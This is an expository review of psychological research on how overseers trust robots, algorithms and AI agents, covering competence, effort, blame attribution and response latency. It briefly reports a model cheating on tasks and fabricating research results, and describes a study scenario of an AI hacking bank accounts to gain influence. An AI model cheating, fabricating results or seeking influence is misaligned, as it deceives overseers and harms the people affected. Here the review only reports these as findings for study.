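# How people weigh competence, effort and group identity when deciding whether to trust automated agents

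## What an overseer judges, and from what evidence

People now give a good deal of work to robots, algorithms and AI systems that act with little supervision, and someone has to decide how far to rely on them. Psychologists and engineers have studied that decision for about half a century, first with autopilots and factory controllers and more recently with chatbots and AI agents. Much of their research is about whether people base the decision on how well a machine performs, how hard it appears to try, or whose machine it is.

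In a summer 2026 trial reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, more credit for experiments, and free access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help and revised their drafts dozens of times in response to automated reviews. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and complained of conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

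One of those graders might have to decide whether to give the agent another question. The code worked, and dozens of revisions look like perseverance. But both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Someone who read the logs for signs of effort could be impressed or annoyed. This decision is still difficult with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee.

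### Trust, reliance and calibration

An automated agent is any robot, algorithm or AI system that gives advice or acts on someone's behalf. The overseer is whoever can accept, check, override or stop what it does. Researchers distinguish the overseer's attitude to the agent from the behaviour that results, although everyday speech calls both "trust". *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the agent's advice or letting it act unchecked.

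Trust makes people more likely to rely on an automated agent, but other factors also matter. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more work than it saves. People may also rely on an agent despite saying they trust it less. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

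In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote about trust between people at work, but most psychological research on trust in AI draws on their model. They emphasize risk, and define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. They also note that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls remove the risk. An overseer who inspects every output and can undo every action faces little risk, and so can use an agent heavily while trusting it very little.

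Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because trust depends on the other party's good will or sense of commitment and a machine has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that this may be right about the concept of trust, but that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

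Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts an agent and the agent's competence, meaning how often and how well it succeeds at a given task. Suppose an agent drafts 100 reports, of which 80 are sound. Writing a report by hand takes an hour. Checking a draft takes fifteen minutes and catches every fault, and each faulty draft then takes an hour to redo. A faulty report that goes out unchecked takes five hours to put right. An overseer who checks every draft spends 25 hours checking and 20 rewriting, 45 in all.

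An overseer who believes that 98 drafts in 100 are sound, when only 80 are, over-trusts the agent. They expect to spend 27 hours if they check the drafts and only 10 if they don't, so they send them out unread and then spend 100 hours repairing the 20 faulty ones. An overseer who believes that only 20 in 100 are sound under-trusts the agent. They expect checking and rewriting to take 105 hours, compared with 100 for writing everything by hand, so they drop the agent and also spend 100 hours. With these figures, any estimate between 25 and about 94 per cent leads to the right choice, so an error in trust does harm only when it changes how the overseer uses the agent.

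Lee and See collected real cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

A single success rate also hides differences between tasks. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. An overseer who trusted the research agents to write code but not to choose experiments would have been well calibrated on both tasks, while a single level of trust would have been wrong for at least one of them.

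### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reduced the grounds for trusting someone to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust a gifted technician with analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague may know the company well and be honest with everyone but feel no attachment to this employee, who would be wise not to tell that colleague about mistakes. Another colleague who means well but doesn't know what to tell whom could seriously damage the employee's career.

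Field evidence supports the list of ability, benevolence and integrity, at least when people judge other people. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months. Trust rose when the firm introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link between employees' opinions of the system and their trust.

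Lee and See proposed three grounds for trust in machines: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. These correspond fairly well to ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. People also infer one ground from another, for instance by guessing at the method from the results. Trust tends to be sturdy when it has several grounds but can collapse quickly when it has only one.

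Neither list includes effort as a separate item. Psychologists use the term for how hard an agent appears to try, which observers infer from signs such as time taken, visible steps or persistence. Effort is also missing from the grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues tabulated from 23 earlier works, which run from expertise and loyalty to discreetness, though one author's "intention to produce" comes near. Lee and See sorted fourteen such lists under their own three headings, and the closest entry there is perhaps "willingness to reduce uncertainty", which they count as process. Everett and colleagues also have no separate category for effort. They divide trust in AI into performance trust and moral trust, and moral trust covers whether a system seems ethical and sincere.

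When something like effort does appear, it tends to fall under another category. Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, studied how language models delegate tasks and used "willingness" to mean the disposition to carry a task through rather than neglect or abandon it. Plebe treats willingness as the active part of benevolence. Treating effort as a form of good intention is doubtful, since people often work hard for selfish reasons and kind people can be lazy.

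People often talk about effort when they explain a failure, and a large body of psychological research describes what follows when they do. That is a reason to consider effort when studying how overseers judge agents, even though effort that never produces results doesn't help someone who relies on an agent to get a job done.

### Trying and being able

An attribution is an observer's explanation of a success or failure, such as ability, effort, luck or circumstance. Fritz Heider argued in 1958 that reaching a goal takes both "can" and "try". Weiner (1985) built on this idea in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* to explain how attributions lead to feelings and then to action. Weiner (2018) notes in a review that people look for causes mainly after results that are both bad and unexpected. Although they could name many causes, people usually attribute success or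 failure in achievement tasks to ability or effort.

On this theory, causes differ in three ways: whether they lie inside or outside the person (locus), whether they last (stability), and whether anyone could have changed them (controllability). When a student fails a test, one possible cause is a lack of aptitude, which lies inside the student, lasts, and is beyond the student's control. Lack of effort also lies inside the student, but it may pass, and the student could have studied. The difficulty of the test and bad luck both lie outside the student, but only the difficulty lasts.

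People's emotional response to a failure depends on whether they think its cause was controllable. A teacher who thinks an able student failed because they didn't study feels anger and blames the student, but a teacher who thinks the student lacked aptitude feels sympathy. Sympathy makes people more willing to help, while anger makes them less willing. Reisenzein (2014) judges that probably no other theory of emotion of this kind has been tested as extensively.

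Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, ran some of the early experiments. They asked 20 male university students to imagine teaching at a grade school and told them whether each pupil had ability, whether the pupil had tried, and how the pupil had done on an exam, on a five-step scale from excellent to clear failure. The students could give each pupil up to five gold stars as a reward, up to five red stars as a punishment, or nothing. They gave more gold stars for better results and, at either level of ability, for effort. Less able pupils got more gold stars and fewer red ones than able pupils. Looking back on the study in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Weiner (1980) noted that the largest rewards went to pupils of low ability who tried and succeeded, and the harshest punishment to able pupils who did not try and failed.

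The findings for results and effort also held in two further groups, 18 high-school boys from a poorer district and 47 women training as teachers. Ability had a weaker effect than effort among the trainee teachers, and its effect did not appear among the schoolboys. The pupils being judged were imaginary, and participants were told which ones had tried, whereas an overseer has to infer an agent's effort from logs and elapsed time.

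A larger difficulty in applying the result to trust is that stars measure what a pupil deserves, while trust is closer to a forecast. Greater ability makes a forecast more favorable, so a teacher who gives a struggling pupil an extra gold star would still pick someone else for the mathematics team. In Weiner's theory, people expect an outcome to repeat when they think its cause will last, as aptitude does. Observers therefore expect a student who failed for lack of aptitude to fail again, even though they sympathize, whereas a student who angered them by not studying might study and pass next time.

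An agent that tried everything and failed may therefore seem to an overseer to deserve less blame and another chance, but on this account it is more likely to fail the same task again than one that didn't try hard. Weiner acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that observers disagree about whether effort lasts. One person thinks "she worked hard this time" and another thinks "she is industrious", and someone who attributes a failure to settled laziness will expect more failures.

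The theory describes judgements of people, who could have chosen to study. People may not think of a program as having had that choice, and researchers have since tested the theory on judgements of robots.

### Effort, warmth and good intentions

Effort is easy to confuse with related qualities such as warmth, which is how friendly and well-meaning an agent seems, and experimenters have sometimes used one of these qualities to stand for another. An agent can seem warmer but less competent. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people found a robot that apologised for its mistake more likeable but less capable. Apologising takes a robot no effort and involves no further attempt at the task, so the finding is about warmth and leaves open how people would have treated a robot that tried again.

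"Intention" is a harder term to pin down because it can mean so many things. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) used it to mean how much risk a simulated drone took. Some drones searched where there were more targets but failure was more likely, while others took the safer option. The drones also differed in capability. The more capable ones always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66 per cent of the time in thunderstorms, while the less capable ones succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and always failed in thunderstorms. The 400 participants decided whether to let a drone choose where to search or to give up some points and take control themselves. Their estimates of the drone's capability and intention were both related to their decisions to delegate, even after accounting for their overall trust.

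The experiment shows that overall trust is too coarse a measure to predict what people will hand over to a machine. It doesn't prove that a machine's good intentions or diligence matter to people, because a cautious drone and a bold one don't differ in either.

A working system can also show effort without good intentions. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (June 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged cases of its model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. The independent evaluator METR tried to measure how long a task, in human working hours, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR treated the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 if it treated them as successes, and METR endorsed neither figure. A long and busy log from such an agent might record hard work at getting around the rules. The episode also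 shows a difficulty in judging competence, because an overseer must decide what counts as an honest success before counting an agent's successes.

The research contains three views of how overseers judge automated agents. The first is that people judge a machine mainly by its results and give little weight to signs of effort or friendliness. The second is that effort counts as well, so people are more lenient with a machine that seems to have tried. The third is that group identity changes how people read both competence and effort. An overseer may excuse a failure by an agent from their own side (the in-group) but take the same failure as proof of incompetence in an agent from a group they see as other (an out-group). A company or country name can mark which side an agent is on, and the loyalty or dislike that comes with the name is the agent's brand identity.

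## The view that machines are judged by competence and results

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) asked people in the United States to judge scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. In one scenario, an excavator clearing ground for a new building digs through a grave that nobody knew was there. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read either the human or the machine version. After more than 80 such experiments, with 5,904 participants, they concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

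An overseer who judged an automated agent this way would look at whether the job came out right and give no credit for trying. One of the stories comes close to testing this. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and the human or machine in charge can either save half of them for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving everyone. The decision-maker tries to save everyone, and the rescue fails. Participants judged a human who made this choice more favourably than a machine that did. The human apparently got some credit for the attempt, though the choice was about how much risk to take, not how hard to work.

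### Harm and intention

For many of the stories, participants rated how wrong the action was, how harmful it was and how intentional it seemed. Hidalgo and colleagues put the ratings on scales from 0 to 1 and fitted the same equation twice, once to judgements of humans and once to judgements of machines:

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI + η + ε

W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention. The term η accounts for some participants being harsher than others overall, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The important term is HI, harm multiplied by intention, because it lets intention matter more when the harm is greater. The coefficients on H, I and HI were 0.368, −0.156 and 0.354 for machines, and 0.208, −0.142 and 0.540 for humans.

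When an act is unintentional, its judged wrongness rises by 0.37 as its harm goes from none to extreme if a machine did it, but by only 0.21 if a human did. When an act does extreme harm, its judged wrongness is 0.20 higher if a machine did it deliberately rather than by accident, and 0.40 higher if a human did.

People judge machines more harshly than humans after accidents, especially those that injure someone, but judge humans more harshly for unfair treatment, such as bias against minority applicants to a university. As Hidalgo explains in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, a general preference for humans would not produce this pattern, because people would then mark machines down by the same amount in every case. Hidalgo and colleagues trace part of the difference to how people judge intentions. People tend to see a human's actions as either highly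 intentional or barely intentional, but they give machines middling scores, so they are less willing to excuse a machine for an accident.

The slogan that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes simplifies the data, as Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge. Harm alone accounts for more than 40 per cent of the variation in how wrong participants judged an action to be, for humans as well as machines, while intention alone accounts for at most 2 per cent. So people judge humans by outcomes too, and intention mostly changes how much the outcome counts. A machine's apparent intentions also count, about half as much as a human's when the harm is extreme. Hidalgo and colleagues also call it "heroic" to assume, as their equation does, that harm and intention are given, because participants' ratings of both depended on whether the actor was a human or a machine.

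Ratings of wrongness, like the stars in Weiner and Kukla's experiment, measure blame rather than whom people would trust next time. Hidalgo's participants also said whether they would replace the machine with a person, or the person with a machine. That is much closer to an overseer's decision, but the equation explains only the ratings of wrongness.

### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, measured something closer to trust by asking people how accurate a prediction seemed and whether they would use it. They varied how long the prediction took, which is a common sign of effort. Their seven studies had 1,928 participants in all.

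In one study, participants imagined being university admissions officers predicting how well students would do. In another, they imagined being sales officers predicting how much of a product would sell. The job required them to consult either a colleague or an algorithm named StatCast. Everyone judged six predictions, three that arrived quickly (e.g. "immediately") and three that arrived slowly (e.g. "after a long pause"). A third study repeated the sales task and also asked participants how much effort had gone into each prediction.

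The table gives standardised effect sizes for slowness in these studies. A plus sign means that slow predictions did better than fast ones. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| What participants rated | Colleague | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, students (304 people) | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy, sales (302 people) | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Accuracy, sales with effort ratings (486 people) | +0.85 | −0.14 |
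| Willingness to use, students | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use, sales | +0.21 | −0.17 |

Every time, participants judged a colleague's predictions more favourably when they were slow and an algorithm's slightly less favourably. In the study with effort ratings, the colleague's slow predictions scored 4.85 out of 7 for accuracy and the fast ones 3.34, while the algorithm's slow predictions scored 4.69 and its fast ones 4.91. The unusually large effect for colleagues may be partly due to the wording, since that study's accuracy question reminded participants how quick or slow the response had been. Efendić and colleagues note that they got similar results for algorithms without the reminder.

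Participants thought a slow prediction had taken more effort, whether it came from a colleague or from the StatCast algorithm. The harder a colleague seemed to have worked, the more accurate they thought the prediction was, but the algorithm's apparent effort didn't affect how accurate they thought its prediction was.

Efendić and colleagues attribute this to how difficult the task seems. About 81 per cent of those asked said that predicting sales is difficult for a human, and about 79 per cent said that it is easy for an algorithm. Extra work is a reason to expect a better answer only when the problem is hard, which explains why the algorithm got no credit for its effort. It doesn't explain why slowness counted slightly against the algorithm, and Efendić and colleagues can only suggest that people may assume a slow program is buggy.

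They tested this explanation by varying the difficulty directly in two experiments with 100 people each. Participants learned that a prediction was either easy, because nine or ten useful pieces of information were available, or very difficult, because only one or two were. When the prediction was difficult, participants judged a slow answer to be more accurate than a fast one. When it was easy, they judged a slow answer to be less accurate in one experiment, and speed made no difference in the other. Perceived difficulty therefore matters, but in both experiments slowness still helped colleagues more than it helped algorithms, which suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation.

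People also don't always penalize machines for being slow. In a supplementary study, participants who believed the source had average expertise rated slow predictions as more accurate, whether a human or an algorithm had made them. In 2026, researchers found that slower chatbots can seem more thoughtful.

People who use the same algorithm repeatedly may become more sensitive to its speed. Efendić and colleagues showed 236 people twelve forecasts of English football matches, all fast for some participants and all slow for the others. Ratings of quality on the first forecast averaged 4.77 in the fast group and 4.33 in the slow group. By the last forecast, the fast group's average had barely changed, at 4.74, while the slow group's had fallen to 3.96. In another study, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard an algorithm called StatCast and ask a colleague instead. They averaged 3.90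 out of 7 after slow predictions and 3.48 after fast ones. A separate group who knew nothing about its speed averaged 3.54, so slow predictions seem to reduce trust more than fast ones increase it.

The last study measured reliance by paying people according to their choices. Two hundred people, half in the UK and half in the US, saw twelve football forecasts and how long each had taken. Fast forecasts took roughly one to three seconds and slow ones eleven to thirteen. Participants picked three forecasts and earned five pence for each that came true. Of the 600 picks, 381 (63.5 per cent) were fast forecasts, compared with the half or so expected if speed made no difference. The share was 67.6 per cent among Americans, who knew less about the league, and 59.3 per cent among the British.

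The researchers had assigned the speeds at random, so a fast forecast was no more likely to be right than a slow one. No one could check the forecasts, because the matches hadn't been played yet. Participants therefore had no results to judge, which limits how far the studies can support the view that people judge machines by results. The studies do show that people look for signs of competence and, in most cases, that they don't count a machine's effort as one. An overseer with a good record of an agent's successes might pay less attention to its speed, but Efendić and colleagues didn't test that.

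### Failures of ability and failures of goodwill

Studies of robots provide some of the best evidence that trust in machines depends mainly on competence. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which found that measures of a robot's performance, such as how often it failed, predicted trust better than attributes such as its personality or likeness to a human. Trust between people seems to work differently. A 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues found that ability, benevolence and integrity had similar effects on people's willingness to be vulnerable to one another.

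One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's errors violate their expectations more than a person's do. In an experiment by de Visser and colleagues, people guessed the next digit in a sequence with advice from a computer, a human-like avatar or a person. They trusted the computer most at first, but their trust in it also fell fastest when the advice became less reliable.

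To separate failures of ability from other kinds of failure, Alarcon's team had people play an investment game. The participant lends real money to a "runner", who collects boxes in a virtual maze to make the money grow and then returns some of it. The runner appears to be either a person or a small humanoid robot, but every move is prerecorded. The runner does well for two rounds, then lets the participant down in the third and fourth. Some runners bump into buildings and wander into areas without boxes, which is a failure of ability. Others collect plenty of boxes but return less than they promised, which is a failure of integrity. A third group shows a lack of benevolence by going for red boxes, whose earnings the runner cannot share.

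In all three cases the participant gets back half of the loan. This makes the game a good test of whether people judge machines by outcomes, because someone who cared only about the outcome would react the same way to all three.

The clearest sign that failures of ability do the most damage to trust comes from an online experiment. Such failures lowered participants' ratings of the runner, and the sums they were willing to lend, more than selfishness or broken promises did. But the experiment presented every runner as a person, because the researchers wanted to check the method before trying it with robots. It therefore can't show whether people hold machines to a different standard.

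When the team studied a robot as well as a person, the results were mixed. In a laboratory experiment, the robot lost more of its rated trustworthiness than the person did after a failure of ability, as the competence view would predict. It also lost more after collecting red boxes for itself, which fits less well with the idea that people care only about a machine's competence. After a broken promise, the robot and the person fared alike. In an online version, the person lost more trustworthiness than the robot. Alarcon nonetheless writes in the summary that failures of ability had much stronger effects than the other failures.

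Lending is a closer measure of reliance than any rating. In the laboratory, participants lent less after every kind of failure, and the drop did not differ between kinds of failure or between robots and people. Later in the report, Alarcon writes that failures of ability had the strongest influence on lending in this experiment, but this contradicts the results given earlier.

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, by Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, reports similar results from a laboratory experiment with 44 participants. Performing badly in the maze lowered ratings of ability more than other kinds of failure did. The kind of failure made no detectable difference to ratings of benevolence or integrity, or to how much participants lent. After the failures, people lent more to the robot than to the person, the opposite of what one would expect if they were less forgiving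 of machines. This may be because the robot sat near the participant while the human partner was in another room. With 44 people spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between kinds of failure, and the researchers themselves call the sample underpowered.

In *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions*, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023) again found a split between opinion and behaviour. Participants rated robots and humans differently on all three grounds for trust but behaved no differently towards them. On the whole, lending in these laboratory experiments fits the outcome rule, since people who lost the same amount cut their loans by about the same amount whatever the reason. However, they did this with human partners too. The evidence also comes from one team using one game, in which the participant's only interest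 was getting money back.

### Machines that seem to plan

Many automated agents now choose their own steps towards a goal, so they may seem more like human workers than an excavator does. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested whether this changes the standard people use. They described a character named Alice to 625 people in the UK, either as a human or as one of four machines. Some of the machines were described as able to plan and act for themselves, which psychologists call agency, and some as able to feel, which psychologists call experience. Participants then judged Alice's part in nine stories, including the excavator and the tsunami.

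People judged machines with a lot of agency more as they would judge a human. They were more lenient about these machines' accidents than about those of machines with little agency, and more severe about their deliberate acts. In the equations that Zhang and colleagues fitted, the wrongness of doing extreme harm without any intention is 0.58 for a machine with little agency, 0.41 for one with a lot and 0.37 for a human. If the same harm is fully deliberate, the figures are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.96. Averaged over all levels of harm and intention, the gap between judgements of machines and of humans was 0.0675 for machines with little agency and 0.0298 for those with a lot.

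The capacity to feel had no robust effect. The exact figures depend on the method, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the terms of the equation that were statistically significant in two different analyses. Still, the result suggests that the outcome rule describes how people judge machines they regard as tools, and weakens as a machine seems more able to decide things for itself. For example, an overseer who thinks of a coding agent as a planner might overlook a crash but be angry if the agent cheated on a test.

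Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied AI systems of this kind more directly. In their story, an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, a user tells the system to make money by hacking. In a second, the user asks only for money and the system decides to hack. In a third, the system also sets the goal, because it has worked out that money would give it more influence. Between 50 and 60 people read each version and rated the blame of the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

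When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87. When the AI had chosen the method, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference. In every version the AI carried out the hacking and people lost money, so participants can't have been judging the AI by the outcome alone. When Carro and Lagnado asked 50 people to explain their answers to the version in which the AI chose the method, 26 per cent of the explanations mentioned intent or foresight and 20 per cent mentioned autonomy.

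Another difference between the versions complicates the comparison, because a user who orders a crime is an obvious person to blame and may have taken some of the blame off the AI. Participants also did not treat the AI just like a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants saw the human as the greater cause of the harm, even when the human did exactly what the AI had done in the original story.

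Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Carro and Lagnado varied effort, so their results don't show whether an overseer who cares a good deal about an agent's intentions would also give it credit for effort.

Participants in both experiments only read about the machine, but people who oversee machines often talk to them. Conversation may bring out habits people learned from dealing with each other. Alarcon describes a review by Nass and Moon of a decade of experiments, which found that people were polite to computers and returned their favours, even though they said afterwards that computers have no feelings. If people do the same with an AI agent, they may give it credit for trying without deciding that it deserves any.

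## The view that effort counts for machines too

In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues asked people to judge a poem. The researchers told some that the poet had spent 4 hours writing it and others 18. People who heard the higher figure thought better of the poem and expected a magazine to pay more for it. In a second experiment, participants compared two paintings by the same artist after hearing that one had taken 4 hours and the other 26. They tended to prefer whichever they thought had taken longer. Kruger and colleagues called this the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging how good something is by how much work seems to have gone into it.

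People rely more on effort to judge quality when quality is hard to see. In a third experiment, participants rated a picture of medieval armour that had supposedly taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours to make. The number of hours affected ratings more when the picture was blurred than when it was sharp. An overseer with no time to check an AI agent's long analysis is in much the same position as someone looking at the blurred picture. Knowing the field may not help much, since participants who called themselves art experts relied on effort about as much as novices did.

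The evidence for the effort heuristic is weaker than it first appeared. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the experiments with the poem and the paintings. According to *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they replicated the finding about paintings but not the one about the poem, and a revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results.

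People don't always treat effort as a sign of quality. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, presented some participants with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent. Whether participants treated hard work as a sign of quality depended on which idea they had in mind. Beliefs about how hard a task is for a machine may have played the same role in the experiments by Efendić and colleagues.

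An overseer could therefore treat effort as a clue to the quality of an agent's work, as in the effort heuristic. Effort could also change how much the overseer blames the agent when the work turns out badly, as in Weiner's theory. Researchers have used robots to test the effect on blame, and mostly algorithms and chatbots to test the effect on perceived quality.

### A robot that drops a toy and a robot that throws it away

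Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, applied Weiner's theory to NAO, a small humanoid robot. They showed 63 people, recruited at a university, videos of the robot failing at seven tasks, one of which was to put a toy giraffe in a box. In the videos shown to 31 participants, the robot seemed to lack ability, and the giraffe slipped from its hands before it reached the box. In those shown to the other 32, the robot seemed to lack effort, and it gripped the giraffe properly but then threw it away.

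After each video, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. "Agency" in the table below combines five questions about how far the robot controlled the situation and could make its own decisions.

| What participants rated | Robot seemed to lack ability | Robot seemed to lack effort |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 |
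| Wish to put the robot away | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Wish to sell the robot | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| Willingness to help it | 3.12 | 3.03 |
| Willingness to let it try again | 3.63 | 3.60 |

Only the differences in agency, blame and disappointment were statistically significant. Participants thought the robot that threw the toy away had more control over what it did, and they blamed it more. Weiner's theory links blame to anger and a refusal to help, but participants were not significantly angrier with this robot, or less willing to help it or give it another try.

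Blame was also low in absolute terms, at only about 2 out of 5 even for the robot that seemed lazy. Respondents flatly denied that the robot had human-like qualities in about a quarter of all answers about the one that seemed lazy and 44 per cent of those about the one that seemed unable.

The last row of the table would matter most to an overseer deciding whether to keep an agent. The two averages are almost identical, but the sample is small. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, so a large effect on second chances is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. Participants also had nothing to lose by letting the robot try again, since they didn't own it or need the giraffe in the box.

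Surprise may explain part of the result. Participants found the robot that threw things away less predictable, and people tend to see a mind behind unpredictable behaviour. When van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for how predictable each participant had found the robot, the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared, and the difference in agency shrank but remained. This doesn't prove that surprise caused the blame, because participants answered all the questions at the same time. Someone who sees a capable robot give up may be surprised because it seems not to be trying, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect of effort.

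It's also doubtful that throwing a toy looks like a lack of effort. A lazy worker usually does too little, for example by working slowly or stopping early. This robot vigorously did the opposite of what the task required, which looks more like refusal. Van der Woerdt and Haselager suggest that participants may have seen the behaviour as playful or stubborn, and they didn't separately check whether participants took it for low effort. The study is perhaps better described as comparing inability with unwillingness. An AI agent that tests three files out of fifty and then stops would be closer to ordinary laziness.

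The trust questions at the end of the survey give a more direct measure. Participants who had more trust in the robot to do its best tended to be more willing to let it try again, with a correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For trust in the robot's competence, the correlation was 0.21. With 63 people, the difference could easily be chance, but the first correlation suggests that perceived diligence may matter for second chances after all. Trust that the robot would do its best had a correlation of 0.79 with trust that it would help, and only 0.16 with trust in its competence. Participants apparently saw trying hard and being helpful as nearly the same quality, which makes effort difficult to measure separately.

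### Waiting for a chatbot

A pause before an answer is one of the few signs of effort a chatbot gives. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes two opposing accounts of how people interpret it. One is that a quick answer seems fluent and reliable, and the other is that a slow answer seems to have taken more care and thought.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) compared the two accounts in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They had 240 people in the United States do three written tasks with the help of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half of the participants created something new, such as a slogan. The others gave advice, for instance by improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. The researchers delayed the first word of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Each participant had the same delay throughout, and once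 an answer began, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the delay was 2 seconds, 6.09 when it was 9 seconds and 6.11 when it was 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 versus 6.19), but the usefulness ratings after 20 seconds didn't differ reliably from those at either shorter delay. So a longer wait made the answers seem somewhat better, but going from 9 to 20 seconds added nothing.

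The delay had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted the information. They also sent about as many requests after long waits as after short ones, and copied and pasted the chatbot's text about as often. The type of task mattered more. People creating something sent 6.2 requests on average, and people giving advice sent 5.1.

These records measure reliance only by how much people used the chatbot, not by whether they checked its answers or accepted bad ones. Participants also had no colleague or second chatbot to turn to if they disliked the wait.

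Tan and colleagues also didn't ask participants to rate how hard the chatbot had worked. The best evidence that some people saw the delay as effort comes from the 140 participants who reported noticing a delay and described how it affected them. About 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, 45 per cent said it made little or no difference, and 14 per cent suspected a technical problem. Nearly a fifth of those who waited 20 seconds for each answer didn't report noticing a delay.

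These results seem to contradict those of Efendić and colleagues, whose participants thought slightly less of an algorithm's forecasts when the forecasts took longer. The length of the wait can't explain the difference, because the slow forecasts in their last football study took between 9 and 20 seconds, which were two of the chatbot's delays.

The kind of task may explain the difference. Advising a friend on a change of career probably seems harder for a machine than forecasting sales, and people can see slow work on a hard problem as a sign of care. But Tan and colleagues didn't compare easy questions with hard ones, so we don't know whether their participants would have been less patient with a chatbot that took 20 seconds to answer a simple factual question, such as what the capital of France is.

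Participants in the chatbot experiment could also attribute the wait to the amount of detail in the answer. A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, whereas a forecast is usually a single number or a predicted winner, which doesn't explain the extra time. One participant who had waited 20 seconds assumed that the chatbot needed the time because it was providing so much information.

People's experience of AI has also changed. Efendić and colleagues published their results in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. As Tan and colleagues point out, users now often choose between a model that answers quickly and a slower one that reasons longer to be more accurate. Someone who has made that choice has a reason to connect waiting with quality, at least for chatbots. Both the difference in tasks and this change in experience could matter, but the two experiments differ in too many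 ways to separate the two effects.

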